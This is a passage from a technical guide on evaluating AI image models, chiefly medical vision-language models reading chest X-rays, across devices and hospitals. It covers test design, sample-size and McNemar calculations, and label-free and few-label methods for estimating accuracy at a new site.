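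*ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use radiology software, offers six named ways to convert scans, including a default window for each type of scan, scaling by percentiles and the raw 16-bit values. Percentile scaling usually ignores the few most extreme pixels, so a small marker affects it less. Screenshots are riskier because in ABRA they include any annotations already on the screen, which in a hospital could include a radiologist's arrow pointing at the collapsed lung.

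The group can try three routes on 100 images that it won't use in the main test, pick one, and record the software and its version. The record should include the resizing code. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* evaluated a medical encoder with a different resizing program from the one used for the developer's published results, and warns that its own figures are therefore not exact reproductions.

### Pairs, archives and simulations

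Test images can come from paired capture, from the hospital's archive, or from software that alters existing images.

| Source of images | Cost | Realism | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired capture | High, with extra radiation for X-rays | Real machines, same subject | How disease looks, if the subjects are healthy volunteers or dummies |
| Archive images sorted by device | Moderate, mostly for expert labels | Real machines and real patients | A device effect hidden or imitated by differences between patients |
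| Simulated changes | Low | Depends on the change | Any difference that nobody thought to simulate |

Paired capture is hard to arrange for collapsed lungs. Doctors can't repeat an X-ray as freely as a laboratory can rescan a slide, and two routine X-rays taken a day apart may not match because the collapse can grow or shrink. The group could image a dummy chest on both makers' machines to compare brightness and noise, but this wouldn't show how many patients the model would miss.

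Archived images are the practical choice for comparing device makers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 archived mammograms from six Swiss screening sites and flagged every one that scored 23 or more out of 100.

| Machine | Women with cancer | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
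| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 81.5–96.1% | 76.9% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 69.6–98.8% | 77.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 47.8–80.9% | 95.4% |

Scores on the Philips machines were about ten points lower than on the others, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. The device is therefore a likely cause, but each site used one machine at a time, so other differences between sites could have contributed. The intervals are wide because even a large archive contains few cancers.

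A hospital can't reuse a correction from a study of another program. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, thresholds set on GE images caused many more false alarms on Philips images. The program that Blum and colleagues tested instead gave Philips images lower scores and missed cancers.

Archive studies can also lose images before the test begins. Blum and colleagues excluded 4,256 examinations because one site's machine did not work with the program for most of the study, and another 485 because of technical problems or incomplete images. A hospital should report such exclusions by device.

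### A grid of real photographs

Photographs show what a full physical test looks like when nobody has to worry about radiation. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a dataset called ImageNet-ES by displaying 2,000 labelled pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them repeatedly. They varied the room lights (on or off) and three camera settings: sensitivity to light (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. For half of the pictures they used four values of each setting, which gives 64 combinations, and for the other half three values, which gives 27. They also took five photographs with automatic exposure under each lighting condition. The total is

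1,000 × 2 × (64 + 5) + 1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5) = 202,000 photographs.

Every combination of settings shows the same pictures, so the labels and content stay constant. Testing these combinations can also reveal interactions that a tester would miss by changing one setting at a time. At the same camera settings, switching the lights on or off changed a model's accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points.

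ImageNet-ES also found that training on simulated changes can improve a model's accuracy on simulated damage without improving it on real photographs. Heavily altering the training images by digital means raised a network's accuracy from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, a standard set of digitally damaged images, but lowered it slightly on the real photographs, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with real photographs from the grid raised accuracy on the test photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%.

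A picture on a screen gives off its own light, unlike most things people photograph. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of subjects that only reflect light, taken under six lighting conditions with the same 27 combinations of camera settings. The table shows average accuracy for 12 models, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures.

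| How the camera settings were chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random combination | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single combination for all models and scenes | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Combination with the highest model confidence in each scene | 85.6% | 59.8% |

Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, but these models often did better with other settings. The best combination also depended on the model and the scene. For example, fast shutter speeds could work well for glowing screens and badly for reflective subjects in the same light. But on the reflective subjects, choosing settings for each scene was only 1.5 points better than the best fixed combination, which the researchers had picked using the correct labels. These results are a poor guide to the size of losses in hospitals, because many of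 the 27 combinations are extreme and produce pictures that are almost black or white.

Later work on CLIP used sensor control, which means choosing camera settings to suit the model. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) photographed each scene at 27 settings and kept the photographs whose features most resembled those of ordinary training images. CLIP then classified altered copies of these photographs, and the most common of its more confident answers was used. With automatic exposure, CLIP scored 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on the Diverse set, compared with 87.6% on the original images. With the selected photographs, it scored 87.9% and 67.3%. Selecting one photograph by confidence gave 82.5% and 61.1%.

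Im and colleagues also tried changing the brightness and colour of the automatic photographs in software. This did not help, and one method's accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 55.7% to 49.7%. Software can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. A 16-bit X-ray file, however, still contains detail that conversion to 256 grey levels would discard. The hospital group could therefore gain from sending two brightness windows of the same X-ray, but it would have to test this. None of these camera studies tested GPT, Gemini or Claude, and users of closed models can't compare features as Im and colleagues did.

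### What simulated damage can show

Simulation is the cheapest way to vary an image, and every altered copy is perfectly paired with its original. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, made a benchmark called MediMeta-C from five medical datasets. They applied seven changes to each dataset (two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, pixelation, and changes in brightness and contrast), each at five strengths, which gives 175 altered test sets.

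The benchmark scores a model by its corruption error:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over five strengths) / (the same sum for CLIP)

A corruption error below 1 means a model made fewer errors than CLIP, but it doesn't show whether the damage made the model worse. BioMedCLIP, a medical image-text model, was right on 37.5% of undamaged chest X-rays, where the options were normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. It also scored exactly 37.5% with one kind of noise, both kinds of blur and changed brightness, probably because it gave nearly every image the same label. A version the researchers trained further scored 60.9% on undamaged X-rays and 43.0% with the same noise. Its corruption error was 0.92, even though its accuracy fell by about 18 points. A hospital should therefore report accuracy before and after each change.

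None of the seven changes imitates a maker's processing software or a detector with a different response to X-rays. Simulation is still useful for choosing which factors to test. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, added noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.76 to 0.47, so anyone planning to use that model should compare low-dose and high-dose images. The group shouldn't drop a factor just because simulating it had no effect, since the real change may still have one.

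### How many images the test needs

Suppose the model catches 90% of collapsed lungs on maker A's machines, and the group wants to detect a fall to 80% on maker B's. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means that four out of five such tests would detect a real fall of this size. With different patients on each device, the number of images per device is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

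where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For 0.9 and 0.8, n is 199. All 199 must show a collapsed lung, because sensitivity depends only on positive cases. The plan to draw 100 from each of the four rows gives 200 per maker.

With paired images, the only informative cases are those where the model is right on one image and wrong on the other. If b is the share of pairs that are right only on the first device and c the share that are right only on the second, the number of pairs is

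n = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

With b = 12% and c = 2%, n is 108.

| Fall | Images per device, unpaired | Right on first only / second only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 685 | 7% / 2% | 280 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 12% / 2% | 108 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 | 22% / 2% | 45 |

Pairing helps because a case that is hard on one device is usually hard on the other. If the two results were unrelated, b would be 18% and c 8%, and the test would need 202 pairs.

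The same formulas apply to specificity, where smaller changes matter. The group takes about 38,000 X-rays a year that show no collapsed lung, so a 5-point fall in specificity would add about 1,900 false alarms. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes 685 normal images per maker. Normal images are easy to find, so the group can take 350 from each of the four rows.

**McNemar's test** checks whether a difference between paired results could be due to chance. Suppose the group sends the model images of 108 collapsed lungs, each at two brightness windows.

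| | Right with window 2 | Wrong with window 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with window 1 | 84 | 13 |
| Wrong with window 1 | 2 | 9 |

The 84 and 9 cases don't favour either window. If the windows were equally good, each of the other 15 cases would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2, in either direction, would occur 0.7% of the time. Window 1 is therefore very likely better. This exact test is slightly stricter than the formula assumes, so planning for about 120 pairs would be safer.

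A split of 8 to 3 would be different, because chance alone gives one at least that uneven 23% of the time. That wouldn't prove the windows are equivalent, because the 95% interval for the loss with window 2 would run from about −1 to 11 percentage points, which still allows a serious loss. A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* found a statistically significant difference of only 0.014 in AUROC between X-ray files and smartphone photographs. The group should decide before the test how large a loss it can accept, and then check whether the interval excludes any larger loss.

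A perfect result also leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If the model missed 3% of collapsed lungs, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of missing none in 100 cases. In general, when a model makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

Random changes in the model's answers make every comparison harder. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* swapped the order in which the prompt named two diagnoses. GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 6% to 11% of patients, depending on the type of scan, while MedGemma, a medical model, changed its answer for 59% to 68%. If random changes added 5 percentage points to both b and c, the number of pairs needed would rise from 108 to 186. The group should keep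 the prompt fixed and use the repeat run from the image-swap check to estimate how often answers change at random.

### Mistakes that spoil the result

Tuning the prompt on the test images makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a group tries 20 prompts on the same 100 images, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 87% by luck. Answers to the same images are related, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still disappear in use. Choosing thresholds on the test images causes the same problem. Blum and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each mammography machine, which raised sensitivity on the Philips machines from 66% to 77% and cut the share of flagged women from 18.6% to 12.7%. They measured this on the same mammograms they had used to choose the thresholds, so the benefit would probably be smaller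 on new images.

Testers should also choose the rule for scoring repeated answers before they see the results. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* asked three models about each of 172 collapsed-lung cases three times and scored each case in three ways, requiring all three answers, at least two, or at least one to be right. Choosing among these rules afterwards could make the model look better or worse. The study included only patients with a collapsed lung, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

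Another common mistake is to test many subgroups and report the one that looks bad. With 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the 5% by 12 corrects for this, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would then take about 350 images per device instead of 199. Naming one or two main comparisons beforehand, such as A against B, needs fewer images, and the other comparisons can be treated as hints to follow up with new images.

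Reporting only an average can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, MedGemma had the best accuracy across seven findings (70%, compared with 62% for the medical model Lingshu). But MedGemma caught only 38% of collapsed lungs, while Lingshu caught 67%. Lingshu also had higher balanced accuracy for this condition on a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapse (0.81 compared with 0.71). The hospital group should report sensitivity, specificity and unanswered images for each of its four rows. Models can differ greatly in how much they leave unanswered. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on hospital cases, and the Claude models answered only about 65% of the cases because of a limit of 100 images per request.

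The final test also needs private images, preferably taken after the model's release, so that the model can't have seen them in training. Public collections are useful for rehearsing the procedure. ReXGradient-160K, for instance, labels each X-ray's manufacturer and institution, and *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) used those labels to test what encoders reveal about the device.

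Few published tests of general-purpose models avoid all of these problems. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* is a useful template because it compares three models with two radiologists on the same chest X-rays. It also uses three prompts, repeated runs and an outside dataset. A hospital would still have to add a comparison of devices.

### Inspection by phone or drone

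Suppose a company wants a general-purpose model to flag cracks in concrete bridges, using photographs from inspectors' phones and from a drone. In this case, paired capture is the cheapest method rather than the most expensive. An inspector can fix two phones to one bracket and photograph 120 cracks with both in a few days. Someone can measure each crack by hand to provide the reference label.

The company can choose which factors to test from its own photographs, since image files usually record the camera and its exposure settings. It would probably vary the camera, the distance and the light, but send every photograph to the model the same way. Messaging apps often shrink and compress pictures, so if an inspector used one, the resulting drop in performance could be mistaken for a fault in the phone.

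Bridges reflect light rather than emit it, so ImageNet-ES Diverse is a better guide here than the photographs of screens. Im and colleagues say inspection suits multiple exposures because the subject stays still. In tests by Baek and colleagues, photographing a scene at all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds, and limiting the choice to 18 fast settings cut this to 0.16 seconds. With the faster method, one small network lost no accuracy on glowing screens, but its accuracy on reflective subjects fell from 39.6% to 31.4%. A drone also moves and vibrates, so it may not be able to use slow shutter speeds. The company should therefore test it in flight, in ordinary wind.

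Twelve photographs of one crack at different distances and exposures count as only one crack in the sample-size formulas. Cracks in the same bridge also share concrete, stains and lighting, so the 120 cracks should come from many bridges. The company should choose its prompt using photographs of bridges that are not in the test.

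## Estimating accuracy at a new site with few labels or none

Collecting 199 confirmed cases for each maker's machines can take years, but the hospital's archive already holds thousands of images without reference labels. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from such images. They all rely on an assumption about how the new site differs from the old one, which a hospital usually can't check without labels.

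### What unlabelled images leave open

Suppose a model detects pneumonia with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a source site where half the patients have the disease, so its accuracy is 85%. At a new hospital, it flags 270 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays. There are at least three possible explanations for this rate.

| What changed at the new hospital | Patients with pneumonia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
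| Only the prevalence | 100 | 81% |
| Only the mix of images, so a flag means what it did before | 302 | 87% |
| The machine, whose images the model can't read, so it flags patients at random | 100 | 68% |

The model could flag 270 of 1,000 patients at the new site in each of three cases. If only the prevalence changed, it flags 90 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 180 of the 900 without it. If flagged and unflagged patients are as likely to have pneumonia as they were at the source site, 82% of the flagged patients have it and 89% of the unflagged patients don't. If the flags are random, the model flags 27% of the patients with pneumonia and 27% of those without it.

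Inspecting the images more closely might rule out one of these explanations, but it can't in general show which is correct. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that labelled source images and unlabelled target images determine a model's accuracy at the target site only if a further assumption fixes p(y | x) there, so no single method works for every kind of shift.

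### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

The simplest estimate is **average confidence**. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If the confidence averages 0.88 over the new site's images, the estimated accuracy is 88%. This assumes the model is well calibrated at the new site, but neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images. Garg and colleagues tested a network on newly collected photographs for ImageNet, a standard set of everyday images. Average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 18 percentage points, and by 6 points after they recalibrated the network on source images.

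**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC) corrects for overconfidence by setting a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled source images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. For example, if the model is right on 85 of 100 source images, and 85 of the 100 have a confidence above 0.93, the cut-off is 0.93. If 360 of 500 unlabelled images at the new site exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 72%. The images above the cut-off need not be the ones the model gets right.

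ATC assumes that the same cut-off still works at the new site. This held for the new ImageNet photographs, where ATC's accuracy estimate was off by 0.8 points. It failed when the categories stayed the same but contained new kinds of things. In one such test, on categories of man-made objects, ATC's estimate was off by 18 points and the estimate from average confidence by 30. A hospital could have the same problem if "abnormal" meant mostly pneumonia at the source site and mostly broken ribs at its own.

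Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model in which a classifier relies partly on a shortcut. ATC estimated accuracy correctly when the shortcut became less reliable, but overestimated it when the new site had fewer clear-cut cases, as one would expect after a move from a ward full of sick patients to a screening clinic.

Average confidence is also a poor guide to performance on rare diseases. If 2% of patients have cancer, the average comes almost entirely from images without cancer. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates confidence separately for each class, which also makes it possible to estimate measures other than accuracy. The paper tests its tool on natural and medical images with several acquisition shifts. Separate calibration is a sensible correction, but the proof above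 still applies because the method uses the source site's labels.

### Accuracy on the line

Other methods use many models at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models on source data and measured each one's accuracy on both source and target data. For many shifts, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

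The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each point of accuracy is hard to gain. For one rebuilt set of small photographs, the published fit is a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. With this fit, a model that is right on 95% of the source images should be right on about 88% of the new ones, and a model at 85% should fall to about 74%.

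*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022; not the ImageNet-ES team) showed how to estimate a and b without target labels, so that a new model's target accuracy can be predicted from its source accuracy. The method measures how often two models give the same answer, then plots each pair's agreement on the source data against its agreement on the target data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between neural networks followed nearly the same one. For the rebuilt photographs, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205, which predicts a target accuracy of 88.6% for the model with 95% source accuracy, less than one point from the accuracy line's prediction.

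Their method's estimates may be unreliable if the agreement points don't lie on a line, because accuracy probably doesn't either. The table gives the average error of several estimates, in percentage points. "Plain agreement" takes the rate at which models agree as their accuracy.

| Change | Average confidence | ATC | Plain agreement | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt set of small photographs | 4.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
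| Satellite images from later years | 2.9 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 13.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

When the hospital changes, models' accuracy at the new site may no longer follow a straight line with their accuracy at the source hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the source hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (guessing) to 95% on slides from a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but strongly altering the training images reduced it. Agreement between models, which can be measured without labels, was just as scattered, so a tester would at least have seen that estimating accuracy from agreement did not apply here.

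Even a simple change to the image can weaken the linear relation. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to photographs, a line explained 44% of the variation in transformed accuracy, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Low-dose X-rays are also noisier, so it would be unwise to assume a linear relation when the dose changes.

These errors are easier to judge when converted into labels. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a random sample of n labelled images misses the true accuracy on average by about

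0.8 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n).

By this measure, the agreement line's 1.3-point error on satellite images matches that of an estimate from 480 labels. On tissue slides, its 5.5-point error matches that of an estimate from 27 labels, and ATC's 11.9-point error matches that from six. For the one hospital change in the table, an expert could have matched the best label-free method with an afternoon of labeling.

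Prompted models add a problem because they aren't fitted to the source site. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to the small photographs without training them on that collection, the models followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets. Two versions of CLIP fell between the two lines. A line fitted to classifiers from one hospital therefore shouldn't be used to predict the accuracy of GPT or Gemini. The rank correlations among mammography encoders suggest a similar but looser relation, though they also came from probes trained on source labels.

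### Predicting which site will fail

A hospital that has already chosen a model needs to know whether it will fail on the hospital's own images. Luu and Tuchinov tested label-free scores for this on their brain MRI data. They compared average confidence and ATC with a version of direction consistency that uses no target labels. Direction consistency measures whether a new dataset's MRI sequences differ from one another in the same way as in the training data. To do this without labels, software sorted the new scans into as many clusters as there were sequences, then matched the clusters to the known sequences.

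The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true accuracy.

| Score | Ranking new datasets for one representation | Ranking whole representations |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| ATC | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Direction consistency without labels | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Confidence separated strong encoders from weak ones well, but for a fixed encoder it barely predicted which datasets would have low accuracy. One likely reason is that a probe has high confidence whenever an image's features lie far from its dividing line, even if the new dataset's classes fall on the wrong sides of it. ATC's estimates also differed from the true balanced accuracy by 0.25 on average, so their absolute values were no more useful than their ranking of datasets.

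An average of 0.37 is better but still too weak to base a decision on. It rose to 0.79 for 3DINO and 0.92 for SAM-Med3D, whose features separate MRI sequences into clear clusters. Early disease is unlikely to form such clear clusters, and someone using a text-only API can't access the features. Luu and Tuchinov note that a few target labels, where available, give a more direct check.

Finding the best model for a new site is easier than estimating its accuracy there, and some results are encouraging. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models on three moves between hospitals. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means that two adjacent models were swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to shorten its list of candidates, but all six might still be too inaccurate.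 The link that Rahman and colleagues found between visual grounding and retained accuracy is also based on comparing models, so it can't identify a difficult site.

A tester can instead edit labelled source images to imitate the new site. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for changes in scanner, patient demographics, and both together. When both changed, the simulated changes in performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in all cases for scanner changes and 83% of cases for demographic changes. For a closed model, this method is a better option than using the model's confidence because it needs only the model's answers, though the study tested ordinary classifiers. The method can't predict the effect of a difference that the editing software doesn't reproduce.

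### When several models agree

A user of closed models can also ask several of them the same question. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested this with eye charts. Six charts each had 61 copies of the letter E, and the model had to say whether each one pointed left, right, up or down. A seventh chart, with ordinary letters, served as a control. The researchers collected 50,420 answers from the chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, in a fast mode and a reasoning mode, but did not record the exact model version at every session.

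Accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT, both in fast mode. The consensus was the most common answer across all models, modes and operators. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, the rate of agreement with this consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. In fast mode, for example, GPT matched the consensus on 97.2% of letters and Gemini on 44.2%.

Asking one model repeatedly would not have been a substitute. On charts where every E pointed the same way, Gemini in fast mode gave the same answer for every letter 96% of the time, but its overall accuracy was 43.0%. It was consistent because it repeated the same mistake across the chart. When all the letters pointed up, it got none of them right.

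The 0.998 correlation is impressive, but the study's design partly explains it. Each combination helps to form the consensus it is compared with, which raises the match slightly. A high correlation is also easier to reach when accuracies vary as widely as they do here, from 43% to 97%. More importantly, the models tended to make different mistakes. Claude usually read "up" as "down", while most of Gemini's wrong answers were the direction "right". With four possible answers, the wrong votes were split, so the correct answer could win with fewer than half of all votes. On a yes-or-no question about disease, every wrong vote goes to the same answer, so the correct one needs a majority.

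Suppose three models are each right on 80% of X-rays, and we estimate each model's accuracy by how often it matches the majority vote of the three. If their errors are independent, the estimate is 84%, which is fairly close. If they all fail on the same 20% of images, they always agree, and the estimate is 100%. A change of machine could easily cause shared errors like these, because all three models receive the same altered pixels.

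*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answered a question on the HELM benchmark incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, at least about twice as often as its baselines predicted. More accurate models had more similar errors, so agreement may become a weaker signal of correctness as models improve. The questions were mostly text, and the overlap may differ for medical images.

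Disagreement between two models sets a lower limit on their errors at any site, without any assumption about the shift. If they give different answers for 30% of images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong on 15% or more of all images. Agreement sets no upper limit on the errors. Disputed images are good candidates for an expert to review first, but the models' accuracy on them shouldn't be used to estimate accuracy at the site, because these images are harder than average.

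The eye chart results are also a reason to run any such check through the product that staff will use. With the more detailed prompt, Claude read 98.6% of the letters correctly through its API and 71.7% through the chat interface in fast mode. Nearly all the gap came from the chart with letters pointing up. The API figures came from an earlier test, so a change of version could have contributed.

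### What 25 to 200 labels can do

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* measured how much a few local labels help. It tested three vision-language models (MedGemma, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med) on six findings, using X-rays from three institutions. One collection comes mainly from US intensive care, another from US outpatients and the third from a Spanish hospital. The researchers asked for the findings both in a written report and through separate yes-or-no questions, which produced more than 345,000 answers.

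The models' errors depended heavily on the site. In intensive care, CheXagent missed 8% to 44% of labelled cases, depending on the finding. At the Spanish hospital, it missed every labelled case of five findings and 89% of labelled cases of the sixth. When asked for a report, MedGemma marked no findings as present there in 21,862 answers. LLaVA-Med marked every finding absent in its reports but present when asked yes-or-no questions. It had also answered "yes" to everything in the image-swap test.

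Differences in false alarms between institutions varied by model. Across all pairs of institutions and findings, 17 differences were statistically significant for MedGemma or CheXagent, but only six of these were significant for both. Since both models were tested on the same images and labels, the labels alone can't explain this. A hospital therefore can't reliably infer one model's weak spots at a site from another's.

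Overall accuracy hid much of this. Each finding was present in less than 10% of the Spanish X-rays, so always answering "absent" would have been right more than 90% of the time. The audit therefore estimated a separate rate for each finding and each answer, such as how often the hospital's label agrees when the model says that fluid around the lung is present. With six findings and two possible answers, each hospital needs 12 rates.

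The researchers treated each institution in turn as a new site. They randomly drew 25, 50, 100 or 200 labelled answers from it and used these, along with data from the other two institutions, to estimate the rates for MedGemma and CheXagent. They scored the estimates on the remaining answers with the Brier score, the average of (estimated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the model's answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always estimating 50% would score 0.25.

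| Way of estimating the rates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Local counts combined with a prior from the other sites (Beta-Binomial) | 0.0853 |
| Regression on the local labels alone | 0.0855 |
| Regression on all sites, with extra weight for local labels | 0.0870 |
| Choosing among seven methods by their results at the other sites | 0.1083 |
| One average rate for everything | 0.1177 |

The first two methods performed about equally well, each leading in about half of the comparisons. Choosing a method by how well it had worked at other institutions did clearly worse than either. The researchers attribute this to the trial runs, which could use only one other institution as a source, while the final estimate used two. Results from three institutions don't show that such selection always fails, but they give a hospital little reason to start with this more complicated approach.

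Local labels mattered most at the intensive-care site. A method that applied rates from the other two sites would have estimated MedGemma's agreement there at 97.0%, when the true figure was 60.2%. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how common the findings were. They were rare at the other two sites, so "absent" was nearly always right, whereas in intensive care they appeared in 19% to 97% of the labelled X-rays, depending on the finding. At the Spanish hospital, the choice between local and pooled methods made almost no difference.

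Switching from written reports to yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for one of the two main models and 11.4 points for the other. A hospital that changes its prompt therefore needs new labels, or at least needs to rerun the model on the images it has already labelled.

All these figures measure agreement with each institution's labels, most of which came from software that reads radiology reports. A researcher who reviewed 150 of the X-rays agreed with those labels only moderately. If it can, a hospital should have experts directly label a small sample of its own images.

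### Combining local counts with a prior

Dividing 200 labels among 12 rates leaves only about 17 for each on average. Suppose a hospital checks 15 cases in which the model reported fluid around the lung, and the model was right in 8. The observed local rate is 53%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. At the sites where others tested the model, the rate averaged 85%.

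The Beta-Binomial method combines the two by treating the earlier experience as a number of imaginary cases. If y of n local answers are right, the prior mean is μ and the prior is worth κ cases, then

estimate = (y + μκ) / (n + κ).

With a prior worth 20 cases, the hospital adds 0.85 × 20 = 17 correct answers, which gives (8 + 17) / (15 + 20) = 0.71. With a prior worth five cases, it adds 4.25, which gives 12.25 / 20 = 0.61. If the hospital had labelled 200 such cases and found 107 right, the two estimates would be 0.56 and 0.54, so the prior would hardly matter.

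The worth of the prior depends on how much the rates vary across the earlier data. If v is their variance, then

κ = μ(1 − μ) / v − 1, with a minimum of 1.

If the source sites' rates typically lie about 8 percentage points from their mean, the prior carries as much weight as 20 cases. If they lie about 15 points away, it carries as much as five. Source sites that resemble one another therefore produce a strong prior, but their similarity is no evidence that the next hospital will resemble them.

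The table shows the typical error of each estimate from 15 labels, at a hospital where the true rate matches the earlier average and at one where it doesn't.

| True rate at the hospital | Local labels only | Prior worth 5 | Prior worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| 53% | 13 points | 13 points | 19 points |

A strong prior more than halves the error in the accuracy estimate at an ordinary site but considerably increases it at an unusual one. A weak prior reduces the error less at an ordinary site but barely increases it at an unusual one. A hospital worried about overestimating the model's accuracy is therefore better off with a weak prior or none.

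The local result can also show that the prior doesn't fit. If the new hospital came from the same range of sites as the earlier ones, and the prior is worth 20 cases, the model would get 8 or fewer of 15 cases right only about 2% of the time. One such result among 12 rates could be chance, but several would be a strong reason to drop the prior and collect more labels.

### Intervals that are too narrow

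The prior also affects the stated uncertainty. The 95% interval for the example runs from about 0.55 to 0.85 with the strong prior and from about 0.40 to 0.80 with the weak prior. If the true rate is 0.53, only the interval from the weak prior includes it.

The audit found this kind of failure in real data. It used the Beta-Binomial method to calculate 95% intervals for the number of correct answers among the remaining X-rays. These intervals should have contained the true number at least 95% of the time, but they did so 87.0% of the time overall, 96.6% at the Spanish hospital and only 78.2% in intensive care. They also contained the true number less often when the model reported a finding (82.0%) than when it ruled one out (88.8%).

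Part of the reason is probably that the calculation treats the prior as known exactly, and that the other institutions supplied about 200 times as much of the data behind that prior as the new site did. The intervals are therefore least reliable at the site that differs most, where a hospital most needs them. Before relying on such an interval, the hospital should compare it with one calculated from the local counts alone and use the more cautious of the two.

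### Labels for rare diseases

A random sample may contain too few sick patients to show how many the model misses. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, a random sample of 200 will include about four who do. It is better to label some images that the model flagged and some that it didn't, then scale the results from each group up to the group's full size.

Suppose the model flags 300 of 5,000 X-rays. Experts check 100 of the flagged images and find disease in 70, then check 100 of the unflagged ones and find it in two. The estimated totals are 0.70 × 300 = 210 detected cases and 0.02 × 4,700 = 94 missed ones, so the sensitivity is 210 / 304, or 69%.

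This estimate is still very uncertain. Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0%, or 11 to 331 missed cases and a sensitivity of 95% to 39%. Checking more of the flagged images would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the images the model cleared. Those images should get most of the labels when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

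If the model provides scores, experts can concentrate on the highest-scoring images among those it cleared. In the audit, the probabilities behind CheXagent's yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.69 at the Spanish hospital, although the model's written reports had missed almost every labelled case there. To extrapolate correctly from the reviewed images, the hospital has to record the probability it had of selecting each one.

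### Choosing a method

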